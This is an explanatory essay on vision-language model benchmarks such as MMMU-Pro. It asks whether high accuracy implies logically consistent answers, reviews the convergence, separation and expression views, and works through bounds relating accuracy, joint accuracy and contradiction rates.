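# Does high accuracy on visual question answering show logically consistent reasoning?

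## Visual question answering, accuracy and logical consistency

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of giving a text answer to a question about an image, such as how many chairs are in a photograph or which line in a chart peaks first. The best systems are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and produce text; some papers call them multimodal large language models. On MMMU-Pro, a leading test of questions about images, the strongest VLMs now answer about nine in ten questions correctly. The question is whether a VLM with such a score understands the relations in an image, or whether it can still contradict itself when asked about the same content in another way.

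### How a VLM answers

A VLM is built around a language model, a network that reads a sequence of text pieces called tokens and predicts the next one. The language model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, so images must also be converted into vectors. In many designs, a second network, the image encoder, divides the picture into small patches and computes vectors from them, and a connecting layer maps those vectors into the space that the language model uses for words. *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) describes several variants among the models tested. LLaVA-1.5 passes the encoder's output through a linear projection into the word space of the language model Vicuna. Fuyu projects image patches directly into its language model's word space, and CogVLM adds trainable visual layers inside its language model.

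The model then reads the image and question as one sequence and writes its answer token by token, often after long written reasoning. If a tester asks two questions about the same photograph in separate sessions, the model has no record of its first answer when it produces the second, and no step compares the two. Many testers also sample each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs.

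### Answer formats and guessing

Benchmarks use three common answer formats. A random guess has a 50% chance of being correct on a yes/no question and a 1/*n* chance on a multiple-choice question with *n* options, which is 25% for four options and 10% for ten. The chance is close to zero on an open-ended question, where the model must produce the word or number itself.

These chance levels raise scores by different amounts. Suppose a model answers a share *k* of the questions correctly without guessing and guesses evenly on the rest, with chance level *c*. Its expected accuracy, the share of single questions it answers correctly in the benchmark's format, is *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*. A model that answers 60% of the questions correctly without guessing in every format would score 80% on yes/no questions, 70% with four options, 64% with ten, and 60% or barely more on open answers.

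Open answers are harder to grade than multiple choice, because the grader must decide whether "0.5" and "1/2" are the same answer. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of multimodal tests, describes how MMMU's evaluation toolkit normalises numbers and text for this purpose. For multiple choice, a program looks for the final letter. The program ignores the reasoning before the letter, so a model that misreads a diagram but picks the right option gets full credit.

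### MMMU and MMMU-Pro

MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro, consists of about 11,500 college-level questions, nearly all with figures such as charts, maps, sheet music and chemical structures. About fifty college students collected the questions from exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects, including art, business, medicine and engineering. About 94% of the questions are multiple choice and the rest are open. Random guessing scores 22.1% on the 900-question validation set. Yue and colleagues had 90 college seniors, three per subject, answer those 900 questions using their textbooks. The weakest seniors scored 76.2% and the best 88.6%. OpenAI's GPT-4V, the strongest VLM that Yue and colleagues tested in full at the time, scored about 56%.

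Some MMMU questions can be answered without the image. One asks which group most strongly supported the Grange, "represented by the standing figure in the cartoon". Some knowledge of American history is enough to pick "Western farmers", and the text-only model Llama-3-70B did so. When asked to label the stages of a viral infection in a figure, the same model wrote that it did not see the image, then used the standard order of the steps to choose the right sequence.

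In response, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) made three changes in *MMMU-Pro*. They first removed questions that text-only models could answer. Four such models tried every question ten times without the image, and had to answer even when they responded that they needed it. The team dropped any question that at least three of the four models answered correctly more than five times, then drew 1,800 questions from the remainder, 60 per subject. The removal rule is fairly lenient, since a question that two of the models answered reliably could stay in, and the team concedes that the dataset may still contain statistical shortcuts.

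Next they raised the number of options from four to ten. GPT-4o wrote candidate options, Claude 3.5 filtered them, and human experts reviewed the result in two rounds. The experts discarded another 70 questions that lacked a clear link to their image, which left 1,730. The expected accuracy of random guessing fell from 24.9% to 12.8%, which is above 10% because some questions have fewer than ten options. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64.7% to 54.0%.

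Fewer lucky guesses explain roughly half of that fall. On the know-or-guess formula above, GPT-4o's 64.7% with four options implies that it knew about 53% of the answers, so it should have scored about 59% with ten. It scored five points less, so it must have picked some of the new wrong options on questions it had previously got right. This fits the team's reading of individual cases, in which models often picked the option closest to their reasoning. That method works less well when several options are close.

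The last change put the question inside the image. Annotators took screenshots and photographs of each question on a display, varying the background, font and size, and the model received only the picture. GPT-4o's score fell another 4.3 points, to 49.7%. Reading the text was not the main obstacle. GPT-4o's transcriptions of the questions had 92.3% string similarity to the originals, and telling it to transcribe before answering changed its score by less than a point.

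MMMU-Pro has 1,730 questions, each in a ten-option text version and a photographed version, for a total of 3,460 items. The official score is the average of the scores on the two versions, which is about 52% for GPT-4o.

### Current scores

Few testers report the official average, and two much-cited leaderboards use different set-ups. On the *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* leaderboard, run by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon both score 89%, and Gemini 4 Argon scores 88%. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* specifies 1,730 questions, the number in only one of MMMU-Pro's two forms, with ten options per question, one attempt at each and no tools.

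The *MMMU Pro* leaderboard from Vals AI, another testing company, uses the easier version with four options. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was first with 90.64%, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 89.88%. Vals AI has since stopped running the test on new models because it considers performance saturated. The scores support this, with fifteen models between 87.5% and 90.7%. Vals AI estimates the standard deviation of a score at about one point, so the order of models with similar scores means little.

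The scores of the current leaders, 90.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 89% for GPT-6.2 Astra, are not a ranking, because the first was measured with four answer options and the second with ten. The set-up alone can change a score substantially. A version of GPT-4o scores 64% at Vals AI, which is close to its four-option score in the original paper and about 12 points above its official average. Under the know-or-guess formula, the two leaders' scores both imply that the model knows about 87% of the answers. The formula is crude, as GPT-4o's extra five-point loss shows, but it gives no reason to think that the model with the higher score is better.

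Vals AI also observes that the leading models have slightly passed the best human experts, who scored 88.6%. The margin is two points, and the human score comes from the original MMMU. For MMMU-Pro, Yue and colleagues estimated the experts' scores from their earlier answers instead of retesting them, which gave 85.4% for the best experts with ten options. Still, the models' scores are very high on hard questions, and any account of what VLMs lack has to be compatible with them.

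### A cup and a plate

None of these figures measures whether a model's answers are logically consistent with each other. For example, a tester might show a VLM a photograph of a table with a cup to the left of a plate, as seen from the camera, and ask two questions in separate sessions: "Is the cup to the left of the plate?" and "Is the plate to the left of the cup?" The correct answers are yes and no, and there are four possible pairs of answers.

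| Cup left of plate? | Plate left of cup? | Correct answers | Can both be true together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 2 of 2 | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | 1 of 2 | No |
| No | No | 1 of 2 | Yes |
| No | Yes | 0 of 2 | Yes |

The last column shows logical consistency, which means that a model's answers to related questions can all be true together, whether or not they are correct. A model that answers yes twice contradicts itself, though one of its answers is right. A model that answers no twice also has one right answer, but it is consistent because both answers would be true if the cup were directly behind the plate. The answers in the bottom row are also consistent, though they are all wrong.

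Joint accuracy, the share of groups of related questions in which every answer is correct, is stricter than accuracy or consistency alone. Only the top row has every answer correct. A jointly correct group is always consistent, because answers that are all true of the same image cannot contradict each other. But a consistent group can still contain wrong answers, as the two lower rows show.

Accuracy and consistency are dissociated when one is high and the other is low. A VLM that saw every picture in mirror image would get every left-right question wrong but never contradict itself. Conversely, if a test asked one left-right question per photograph and the correct answer was always "yes", a model that answered yes to everything would score 100%. If it were also asked each question with the two objects swapped, it would contradict itself on every photograph. Real benchmarks avoid such an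 obvious flaw, but the example shows that a score based on one question per photograph doesn't measure whether a model's answers to related questions are consistent.

Repeating the same question is a different check, although testers often use the word "consistent" for that too. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test on scientific images, each model attempts 161 tasks three times and earns credit for a task only if all three answers are right. The best model in November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon, earned credit for 103 tasks, or 64%. This is a demanding form of joint scoring, but it only covers repeats of one question. A model that said yes to both questions about the cup and the plate, three times each, would look perfectly stable despite contradicting itself.

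### Three properties behind one score

A reader might take a high VQA score as evidence of three distinct things about a model. The first is that it uses the image, so its answer changes if the cup moves to the other side of the plate. The second is that it understands relations such as "left of". If it does, it recognizes that swapping the two names makes a true statement false, for any two objects and not just for familiar arrangements. The third is that its answers are logically consistent with one another.

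Using the image, grasping a relation such as "left of", and answering consistently are separate abilities. A VLM that answers yes to "Is the cup left of the plate?" whenever both objects are present is using the image, since it would answer no for a photograph of an empty table. But it has no grasp of "left of", and it contradicts itself by also answering yes when the names are swapped. A model that receives no image might answer as if cups always stand to the right of plates, as they do at many set tables, and its answers would be consistent and often correct. A model that handles "left of" well in general may still misread a cluttered photograph on one run and contradict an answer it gave on another. A single contradiction is therefore only weak evidence that a model doesn't grasp the relation, while a regular pattern of contradictions is much stronger evidence.

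MMMU-Pro tests use of the image more directly than it tests relations. It filters out questions that text-only models can answer, but the filter is lenient, as described above, and doesn't establish how many of the remaining questions a current model could answer without the image. The benchmark gives only indirect evidence about relations because its questions deliberately mix perception, subject knowledge and reasoning. When Yue and colleagues sorted 150 of GPT-4V's errors on the original MMMU, they attributed 35% to perception, 29% to missing knowledge and 26% to reasoning. Correct answers can't be sorted this way, because the model may have read a relation off the figure or already known a fact that made the figure unnecessary.

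The benchmark's score does not measure whether a model's answers agree with each other, although the questions would allow a simple check. Every question appears twice, once as text with a figure and once as a photograph, with the same correct option. The official score averages the two versions, so it does not show whether a model got the same questions right in each. Yue and colleagues did examine some of the questions that a model answered correctly as text and wrongly as a photograph. In one case, the photographed version led the model to focus on an image from the First World War and choose the League of Nations, missing the context that pointed to the Second World War and the United Nations. Such a question gets half credit in the average, but would get none under the kind of joint scoring that NaturalBench applies to its paired images and questions.

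## Three views on what a high score shows

Researchers who compare VLMs' accuracy with their consistency make three different arguments about how the two relate. On the convergence view, a model that gets more objective questions right contradicts itself less. On the separation view, a model can answer correctly without using the relations in the image, so its accuracy is weak evidence of its consistency. On the expression view, many contradictions arise when the model turns what it has worked out into an answer, so a model that contradicts itself may still have the relevant knowledge. Few authors hold any of these views in a pure form.

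### The convergence view

Correct answers about the same image never contradict each other, so every contradiction requires at least one error. A model that makes few errors therefore has few chances to contradict itself.

Chou, Chandhok and colleagues (2024), whose *MM-R3* benchmark uses reworded questions and altered images, accept this point for objective questions, such as what colour an object is. But they add that the VLMs of the time were far from accurate enough for it to help. They argue that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for a model to be robust and trustworthy. A model is unreliable if its answer depends on the phrasing, and it is no better if it always gives the same wrong answer.

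A defender of convergence could reply that the leading models have since reached high accuracy, at least on MMMU-Pro, so most of the old contradictions should be gone. This reply is somewhat persuasive, but it depends on two conditions.

The questions must have a single right answer. Chou and colleagues point out that graders of more subjective tasks tend to accept anything close to one of several reference answers, so two different answers can both earn credit. In their opening example, the older model BLIP-2 is asked in three different wordings why horses wear green fabric around their ankles. It answers that the fabric protects the horses from splinters, that it protects their legs, and that it makes the hooves more visible. Chou and colleagues count this as inconsistent because they require equivalent answers to equivalent questions. But one piece of fabric could do all three things,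 so the answers are logically consistent.

The model must also be accurate on the related questions, which a benchmark with one question per image leaves out. The convergence view needs the further assumption that a model does about equally well on all versions of a question, which the separation view denies.

### The separation view

Suppose a photograph shows six chairs and the options are 2, 5, 6 and 11. A model with a rough estimate of "five or six, probably six" picks the right option because it only has to choose the likeliest number on the list. If asked separately whether there are five chairs and whether there are six, it might answer yes both times.

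Gu, Leong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs* that a model that must select one of several options might exploit cues other than the relation between image and text. They also cite a concern from Kalai and colleagues (2026) that scoring by accuracy rewards unwarranted guessing.

Gu and colleagues base their remedy on the distinction between sufficient and necessary conditions. An ordinary VQA item tests whether the image and question are enough for the model to produce the answer, but not whether it would withhold that answer if either were different. A model that understands the problem should do both, which means accepting the right option and rejecting each of the others when they are presented one at a time. They built this requirement into a metric, VL-LCM, and found that the consistency of 11 open models was well below their accuracy. They concede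 that a biased model can consistently give a wrong answer, and that not every relation between words and images is a clear yes or no.

In *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints*, Jing, Zhou and colleagues (2026) draw a stronger conclusion from contradictions. In their main example, a model shown a photograph of a baseball batter answers that the batter has hit the ball, then that the ball is flying towards the batter, although a ball the batter has just hit should be flying away. Jing and colleagues take such pairs as a sign that models exploit spurious correlations, features that often accompany the right answer without making it right. A model might have learned that a swinging batter usually goes with the word "hit", and that balls in baseball photographs usually fly towards the batter. Each habit would earn a good score on single questions,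 but the answers would clash because neither depends on where this particular ball is going.

That explanation is plausible, but a contradiction alone doesn't establish it. If the ball is a small blur, a model that understands batting could still misjudge it on one of the two questions. The questions are also equivalent only given the image, since a ball that the batter missed also moves away once it has passed. Jing and colleagues allow for this by defining two questions as equivalent if the answer to one follows from the other together with the image.

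In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) extend the argument from the options and wording to the image itself. They withheld the images from benchmark questions, and leading models kept on average 70–80% of their usual accuracy. The models often described images they had not been given. Such answers can be correct and coherent, with fluent reasoning about visual details, so neither the accuracy nor the written reasoning proves that a model used the image.

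Asadi and colleagues hypothesize that the cause lies in how VLMs are trained. The language model inside a VLM has usually been trained on a vast amount of text before it receives any images. Training with images then rewards the correct next token, however the model arrives at it, and the model may find it easier to use the question's text than the picture, whereas a person who hadn't learned from so much text would have to look at the picture.

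Asadi and colleagues conclude that current tests often cannot distinguish visual understanding from effective inference without the image. They do not claim that models never use images or that all high scores are invalid. A model that can answer a question without the image may still use the image when it has one. In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus takes the findings as a reason to think that many jobs requiring visual understanding, such as architect or film editor, are probably safe until "entirely new techniques" arrive. That forecast depends on a claim about what models are unable to see, which Asadi and colleagues do not make.

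### The expression view

The expression view holds that many of the contradictions arise after the model has assigned a probability to each possible answer, when a rule selects one. *NaturalBench* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2024) pairs two similar images with two questions, each with a different answer for each image. It found that most VLMs lean towards certain answers whatever the image shows, namely "Yes" for yes/no questions and "B" for multiple choice.

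This answer bias can hide a model's ability to tell images apart. Suppose a model sees one photograph with the cup to the left of the plate and another with the cup to the right. When asked whether the cup is on the left, it gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for the first photograph and 0.6 for the second, and "no" the rest. It answers yes both times and gets the second photograph wrong, but it correctly gave "yes" a lower probability when the cup was on the right.

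Under Li and colleagues' selection rule, the model answers "yes" when *P*(yes) − *P*(no) > *τ*, where the threshold *τ* is normally zero. The differences in the example are 0.8 and 0.2, so a threshold of 0.5 would make both answers correct without changing what the model has learned. The same threshold could remove a contradiction about a single photograph, if the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.9 for "Is the cup left of the plate?" and 0.6 for "Is the plate left of the cup?"

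When Li and colleagues chose a threshold for each group of four image–question pairs, so that the model had to give each answer twice, group accuracy rose by at least 35 points for every model in the analysis. The adjusted score measures whether a model ranks the correct combinations of image, question and answer above the incorrect ones. But they acknowledge that this is no longer the same task as answering one question about one image. The tester can set the threshold only by knowing that the answers in the group alternate. A user with one photograph doesn't know this, so they get the biased answer.

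Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, make a related argument about scoring rules. Some tests of relations present two images and two captions, and the model gives each of the four image–caption combinations a similarity score. In Winoground, both captions contain the same words in a different order. Under the usual rule, GroupScore, the model passes only if both correct combinations score higher than both wrong ones. Under the alternative, GroupMatch, it passes if the two correct scores add up to more than the two wrong ones. If the correct combinations score 0.9 and 0.6 and the wrong ones 0.7 and 0.5, the model fails under GroupScore because 0.6 is below 0.7, but passes under GroupMatch because 1.5 is above 1.2.

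Zhu and colleagues conclude that GroupScore systematically underestimates what models can do. Their alternative, GroupMatch, is also easier to pass by luck, since random scores succeed half the time, compared with one time in six under GroupScore. GPT-4.1 scored 69.75 on Winoground under GroupScore and 91.38 under GroupMatch. As a share of the distance from chance to a perfect score, its result rose from about 64% to 83%, so luck accounts for only part of the gain. Correcting for chance matters more for SigLIP-B16, a model that only scores how well images and texts match. Its score rose from 10.25, which is below chance, to 67, only a third of the way from chance to perfect.

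GroupMatch has the same weakness as the adjusted threshold, because it relies on each caption belonging to exactly one image. Zhu and colleagues show that fine-tuning a model on the pairings it chose can turn a correct match into a correct GroupScore, but this fine-tuning also relies on the pairs in the test.

### Competence and performance

Psychologists and linguists have long separated competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that comparisons between people and machines need the same distinction. For example, infants in experiments stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on something, which suggests that they expect unsupported objects to fall and that they drop their toys because they have poor control of their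 hands.

Machines have constraints of their own. Some image classifiers have to choose from a fixed list of labels and give answers that seem bizarre, such as confidently labeling a pattern of visual noise as a familiar object like a crossword puzzle. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from labels on the same list, people picked the classifier's label more often than chance would predict.

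The distinction can also confirm that a model lacks an ability. Firestone describes older image networks that easily learned to judge whether two shapes touched, or whether one enclosed the other, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. People and networks chose between the same two answers, so limited answer choices could not explain the failure. A defender of the expression view must therefore identify a specific constraint and show that the model answers correctly once it is removed.

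Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe three constraints that can make a competent language model fail:

- **Extra demands of the task.** A model may give "every child has studied" a higher probability than "every child have studied", yet do worse when a tester asks it which sentence is better.
- **Too little computation.** A model may fail when it has to answer at once and succeed when it can reason step by step.
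- **Competing mechanisms.** A small network trained on a form of addition had learned a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier still interfered with its results.

Each has a plausible counterpart in VQA, such as a required answer format, an answer without written reasoning, or a habit of saying yes.

Researchers disagree about whether the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests treating the probabilities a model assigns to text as its competence, and its responses to prompts as its performance. The paper also quotes Katzir (2023), who argues instead that a language model's failures are failures of competence and that more time and resources would not help. The claim about time now looks wrong because, as Millière and Rathkopf note, the same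 model can go from failure to success on the same task when it is allowed a longer chain of reasoning.

They also propose judging competence by whether a method generalises, a standard useful to both sides. A model that looks up memorised sums is not competent at addition, because it fails on new sums, but a model with a general method is competent even if no human adds that way. Similarly, relying on a cue in the answer options is not competence in reading images, because the cue stops working when the tester changes the options.

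Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, found that accuracy both overstated and understated models' abstract reasoning. They gave OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 480 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The models also had to state the rule, and the researchers judged whether that rule used the intended concept, such as removing the top and bottom objects.

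With the grids written as numbers, o3 solved about 76% of the puzzles, compared with 73% for people who saw them as images. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people. On the puzzle about top and bottom objects, Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size and then by the arbitrary number that stood for each colour. The pattern reversed when the models saw the grids as images, with o3 stating the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but producing the right grid for only 29%.

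The rule a model states may differ from the one it used, although the stated rule matched the grid in over 90% of the cases the team examined. The results come from grid puzzles and 2025 models, so the percentages don't carry over to current VQA scores. Still, they make it hard to argue that accuracy only overstates reasoning or only understates it.

### Where the views disagree

The views differ on five points. The authors above do not state every prediction in the table, but each follows from the arguments.

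| Disputed point | Convergence | Separation | Expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does accuracy guarantee? | If it is high on all the related questions, few contradictions | Little about versions of a question that the benchmark never asked | Less than it seems, because wrong answers can hide knowledge |
| Do answers follow the image? | Yes, in accurate models | Often not, and many right answers survive without the image | The probabilities do, even when the chosen answer stays the same |
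| Do answers survive a new format or wording? | Yes, apart from ordinary errors | Many do not, well beyond ordinary errors | Failures lean one way, such as towards "yes", and shrink after correction |
| What causes contradictions? | The same errors that lower accuracy | The model lacks the relevant information or relies on other cues | The model has the information but its answer does not reflect it |
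| Do better models close the gap? | Yes, as accuracy rises | Only if they stop relying on cues, which higher accuracy does not ensure | Yes, if they express their knowledge better, even without seeing more |

To decide between convergence and separation, a tester has to measure accuracy on every question in a related group, then compare the number of contradictions with the number that ordinary errors would produce. A low rate of fully correct groups is not enough evidence, because even independent errors make a model less likely to get a whole group right.

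Separation and expression are harder to tell apart, because both can describe the same probabilities. One example is the model that answers yes to both five chairs and six chairs but picks six from the list. On the separation view, the model never ruled out five, and the list helped it choose six. On the expression view, it gave six the higher probability but answers yes at too low a probability. A tester could set a probability threshold for answering yes on one collection of images and apply it unchanged to another. If most contradictions disappeared, a general bias towards "yes" would be the likely cause. If every group of questions needed its own threshold, the model could still rank answers within a group, but that would be little help to someone asking a single question.

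## What accuracy and consistency can guarantee about each other

Since every contradiction requires an error, some simple counting shows how tightly a model's accuracy limits its contradictions.

### Bounds on joint accuracy

Suppose a VLM answers two questions about each of 100 photographs and gets 90% of the 200 answers right. If its 20 errors are on 20 different photographs, it gets both answers right for the other 80. If the errors are paired on 10 photographs, it gets both right for the other 90. Joint accuracy, the share of photographs with both answers right, must therefore lie between 80% and 90%.

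With *k* questions per photograph and an average accuracy of *a*, the model makes *k*(1 − *a*) errors per photograph on average. Each error affects only one photograph, so joint accuracy, the share of photographs with every question answered correctly, is at least 1 − *k*(1 − *a*). Joint accuracy also can't exceed the accuracy on the hardest question in the group, so it can't exceed *a*. With four questions per photograph, 90% accuracy means 40 errors per 100 photographs, so joint accuracy is at least 60%. At 75% accuracy there are 100 errors, enough for one on every photograph, so joint accuracy could be zero.

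The independence baseline is the joint accuracy expected if an error on one question did not change the chance of errors on the others. When each of the *k* questions has accuracy *a*, the baseline is *a*ᵏ.

| Questions per group | Accuracy | Lowest possible joint accuracy | Independence baseline | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 80% | 81% | 90% |
| 4 | 90% | 60% | 65.6% | 90% |
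| 4 | 95% | 80% | 81.5% | 95% |
| 4 | 75% | 0% | 31.6% | 75% |

At high accuracy, the baseline is just above the lowest possible joint accuracy, because independent errors rarely occur on the same photograph. If a VLM is 90% accurate on each question in a pair, the baseline is 81% and the minimum is 80%, so the model can do at most one point worse than the baseline. A model with a joint accuracy of 60% on pairs therefore can't be 90% accurate on those questions, whatever it scored elsewhere.

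When the two questions have different accuracies, the share of cases in which a model gets both right is at least the sum of the accuracies minus one (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of the two. Jiang and Zhai (2026) prove this in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* and show that every value in between is possible. The range is wide for a model with middling accuracy. GPT-4o scored 54.0% and 49.7% on the two versions of MMMU-Pro, so it may have got anywhere from 3.7% to 49.7% of the questions right in both. A model that scored 89% on each version must have got at least 78% right in both.

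### Contradictions between two equivalent questions

"Is the cup to the left of the plate?" and "Is the plate to the right of the cup?" always have the same correct answer. If a model answers yes to one and no to the other, exactly one answer is wrong. A model with 20 errors over 100 such pairs (200 questions) can therefore contradict itself on at most 20 pairs, and on fewer if it gets both questions wrong in some pairs. So the contradiction rate, measured over pairs, can't exceed twice the error rate, measured over questions.

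If the errors are independent, the model answers both questions correctly in a fraction *a*² of the pairs and both incorrectly in (1 − *a*)². Its consistency is therefore *a*² + (1 − *a*)², or 82% at an accuracy of 90%. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares vision models with people, applies the same formula to two observers. If each is 95% accurate and they err independently, they agree 90.5% of the time, so raw agreement mostly reflects their accuracy.

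Consistency also limits accuracy. If a model's consistency is *c*, its accuracy must lie between (1 − *c*)/2 and (1 + *c*)/2, so a perfectly consistent model can have any accuracy from 0% to 100%. *VisualOverload* (2025), a test of VLMs on crowded scenes, includes opposite questions such as "Is it day?" and "Is it night?" Average consistency was 83.3% on the easier questions about the whole scene and 60.6% on harder reasoning questions. If the questions are exact opposites, average accuracy on the harder ones can't have been above about 80%.

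Results from Jiang and Zhai show why the baseline matters. They gave language models text puzzles about people standing in a line. Each puzzle lists, in shuffled order, who is directly in front of whom, and asks whether one person is in front of another. An equivalent version rewords some statements, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy". With 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the original puzzles correctly, but answered both versions correctly in only 56.8% of pairs.

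This apparent collapse is slightly smaller than independent errors would produce. GPT-4.1's average accuracy over the two versions was 73.1%, so independent errors would leave about 53% of pairs fully correct. Its two answers agreed in 67.3% of pairs, compared with an expected 60% or so. The excess in agreement is always twice the excess in joint accuracy, because both measure the covariance between being right on one version and being right on the other.

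GPT-4.1 changed its answer in nearly a third of the pairs, and users have reason to care about that. But its errors on each version are enough to account for that many contradictions, so the number isn't evidence of an additional defect.

Answer bias can also produce consistency, so it requires a different baseline. A model that ignores the photograph and randomly answers yes 90% of the time gives matching answers on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of equivalent pairs, the same rate as a model with 90% accuracy and independent errors. If half of the correct answers are yes, the biased model's accuracy is 50%. Jiang and Zhai also subtract the agreement expected from a model's overall share of yes answers. The small model Qwen3.5-9B gave consistent answers on 75.3% of the puzzles with eight people, but its corrected score, averaged over all lengths, was zero.

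### The bounds apply only to the questions tested

All of these limits apply only if the tester measured accuracy on the same questions that make up the groups. Suppose a VLM picks the right number of chairs from four options for 90% of photographs. Its accuracy on yes/no questions such as "Are there five chairs?" and "Are there six chairs?", each asked separately, could still logically be anything from 0% to 100%.

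If the tester then measures the accuracy of the yes/no answers and finds 60%, the model must have answered both the multiple-choice and the yes/no question correctly for between 50% and 60% of the photographs. Without that second measurement, the range is 0% to 90%.

The images matter as much as the format. A model could score 90% on textbook diagrams and much less on photographs of crowded kitchens, and only its score on the photographs would limit how often it could contradict itself about them.

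### Low joint accuracy without contradiction

A model can have low joint accuracy without contradicting itself. If it gets the colour of a car wrong and the number of people right, it fails that group of questions, but both answers could be true of another photograph.

*Which Differences Matter?* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026) separates accuracy from consistency completely in text-only experiments. A model applies an arithmetic rule to a set of numbers and chooses an answer, such as whether the result is above zero. Each group of four questions combines two rules with two sets of numbers, and the correct answer changes whenever the rule or the set of numbers changes. The four calculations are separate, so no answer can contradict another. Jev, a commercial decision service, answered 55.3% of individual questions correctly but got all four right in only 22.1% of groups. A small Qwen model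 that the team had fine-tuned scored 53.1% and 13.2%.

Both joint scores are well above *a*⁴, which is 9.4% for Jev and 8.0% for the Qwen model. To find a fairer baseline, Lai and colleagues shuffled predictions between groups 1,000 times, swapping only those with the same task, number of options, position in the group and correct answer, so that each type of question kept its own accuracy. The shuffled groups were fully correct 21.3% of the time for Jev and 12.2% for the Qwen model, close to the real figures. Most of the excess over *a*⁴ therefore came from treating all the questions as equally hard.

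The baseline is higher when some groups of questions are easier than others. Suppose half of the photographs are so clear that a VLM is always right about them, and it is 80% accurate on the rest. Its average accuracy is 90%. With four questions per photograph and independent errors, it answers all four correctly for every clear photograph and for 0.8⁴ = 41% of the others. That is 70.5% of all photographs, five points above the 65.6% expected if it were 90% accurate on every photograph.

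Differences in accuracy within a group lower the baseline, though by less. If a model always answers two of the four questions correctly and has 80% accuracy on the other two, its average is again 90%, but independent errors give a joint accuracy of 0.8² = 64%, compared with 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%. A benchmark that adds a harder version of each question will therefore show a somewhat larger fall in joint accuracy than *a*ᵏ predicts, even if errors are independent.

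The choice of baseline also mattered for single tasks in Lai and colleagues' results. When the task was to pick the record with the highest value, both systems got all four answers right in 13.2% of groups, while the shuffled groups averaged 7.6% for one system and 8.8% for the other. When the team kept the predictions for each pair of rules together, the expected figures moved closer to 13.2%. A difference between a result and a baseline is therefore evidence only about the links that the baseline leaves out.

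### Conditional violations

Many logical rules have the form "if the model gives this answer to one question, it must give that answer to another". For example, if a VLM answers yes when asked whether a photograph shows exactly six chairs, it must answer no when asked whether the photograph shows exactly five. A model that answers no to every such question never breaks this rule, even though its answers don't depend on the photograph.

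*A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) defines two rates. The global violation rate is the share of all groups in which the model breaks the rule. The conditional violation rate is the share among only those groups in which the "if" part of the rule is true.

In one study, BERT, an early language model, judged whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. If sentence P entails H, and H contradicts Z, then P must contradict Z. BERT scored about 90% on SNLI, a standard test of this task, but broke the rule in about 46% of the cases where it applied. A version trained on two datasets broke it in 49.6% of applicable cases, but in only 1.8% of all sentence triples. The second figure looks negligible because the rule applied to fewer than 4% of the triples.

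Accuracy also limits the conditional violation rate far less than the global rate. With three questions per triple, the global rate can't exceed 3(1 − *a*), or 3% at an accuracy of 99%. But if the rule applies to only 3.6% of triples, a model with that accuracy could still break it in more than 80% of the cases where it applies. BERT's 90% accuracy didn't bound either rate, because it was measured on SNLI's sentences, while the team looked for violations among image captions.

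The rate at which a model breaks a logical rule, among cases where the rule applies, should also be compared with the rate expected by chance. For example, if one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first. Li and colleagues tested BERT on this rule by swapping the sentences in 100,000 pairs. In one run, BERT reported a contradiction in at least one order for 26,803 pairs, but in both orders for only 10,712 of them, so it broke the rule in 60% of the pairs where it reported any contradiction. It reported contradictions about 19% of the time in each order. If its verdicts in the two orders had been unrelated, it would have broken the rule in about 90% of applicable cases, so BERT was badly inconsistent, but much less so than chance would predict.

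The conditional rate is also subject to a selection effect. The captions came from randomly chosen sentences on the same topic, most of which neither entail nor contradict each other. The rate counts the cases in which BERT reported a contradiction, so many of them were probably false alarms. It is the better of the two rates for judging whether a model follows a rule, but it overstates how often a typical user would run into a violation.

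### Answers that agree and are wrong

A change to a model can raise its consistency but lower its accuracy. Jiang and Zhai tested the model Qwen3-8B by switching off selected attention heads, which are small components that move information between words. Agreement between the two versions of a puzzle rose from 81% to 93%, but accuracy on the original version fell from 64.5% to 59%. Rewarding only agreement during training would risk the same result.

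Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, measured how often strong models are consistent but wrong on text-only questions. They took 200 questions from each of four sets. Three sets contain multiple-choice questions from professional finance exams, and the fourth requires calculations from financial tables. A language model wrote three variants of each question for up to ten types of change, such as new wording or reordered options, and another model checked them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered the originals and the variants.

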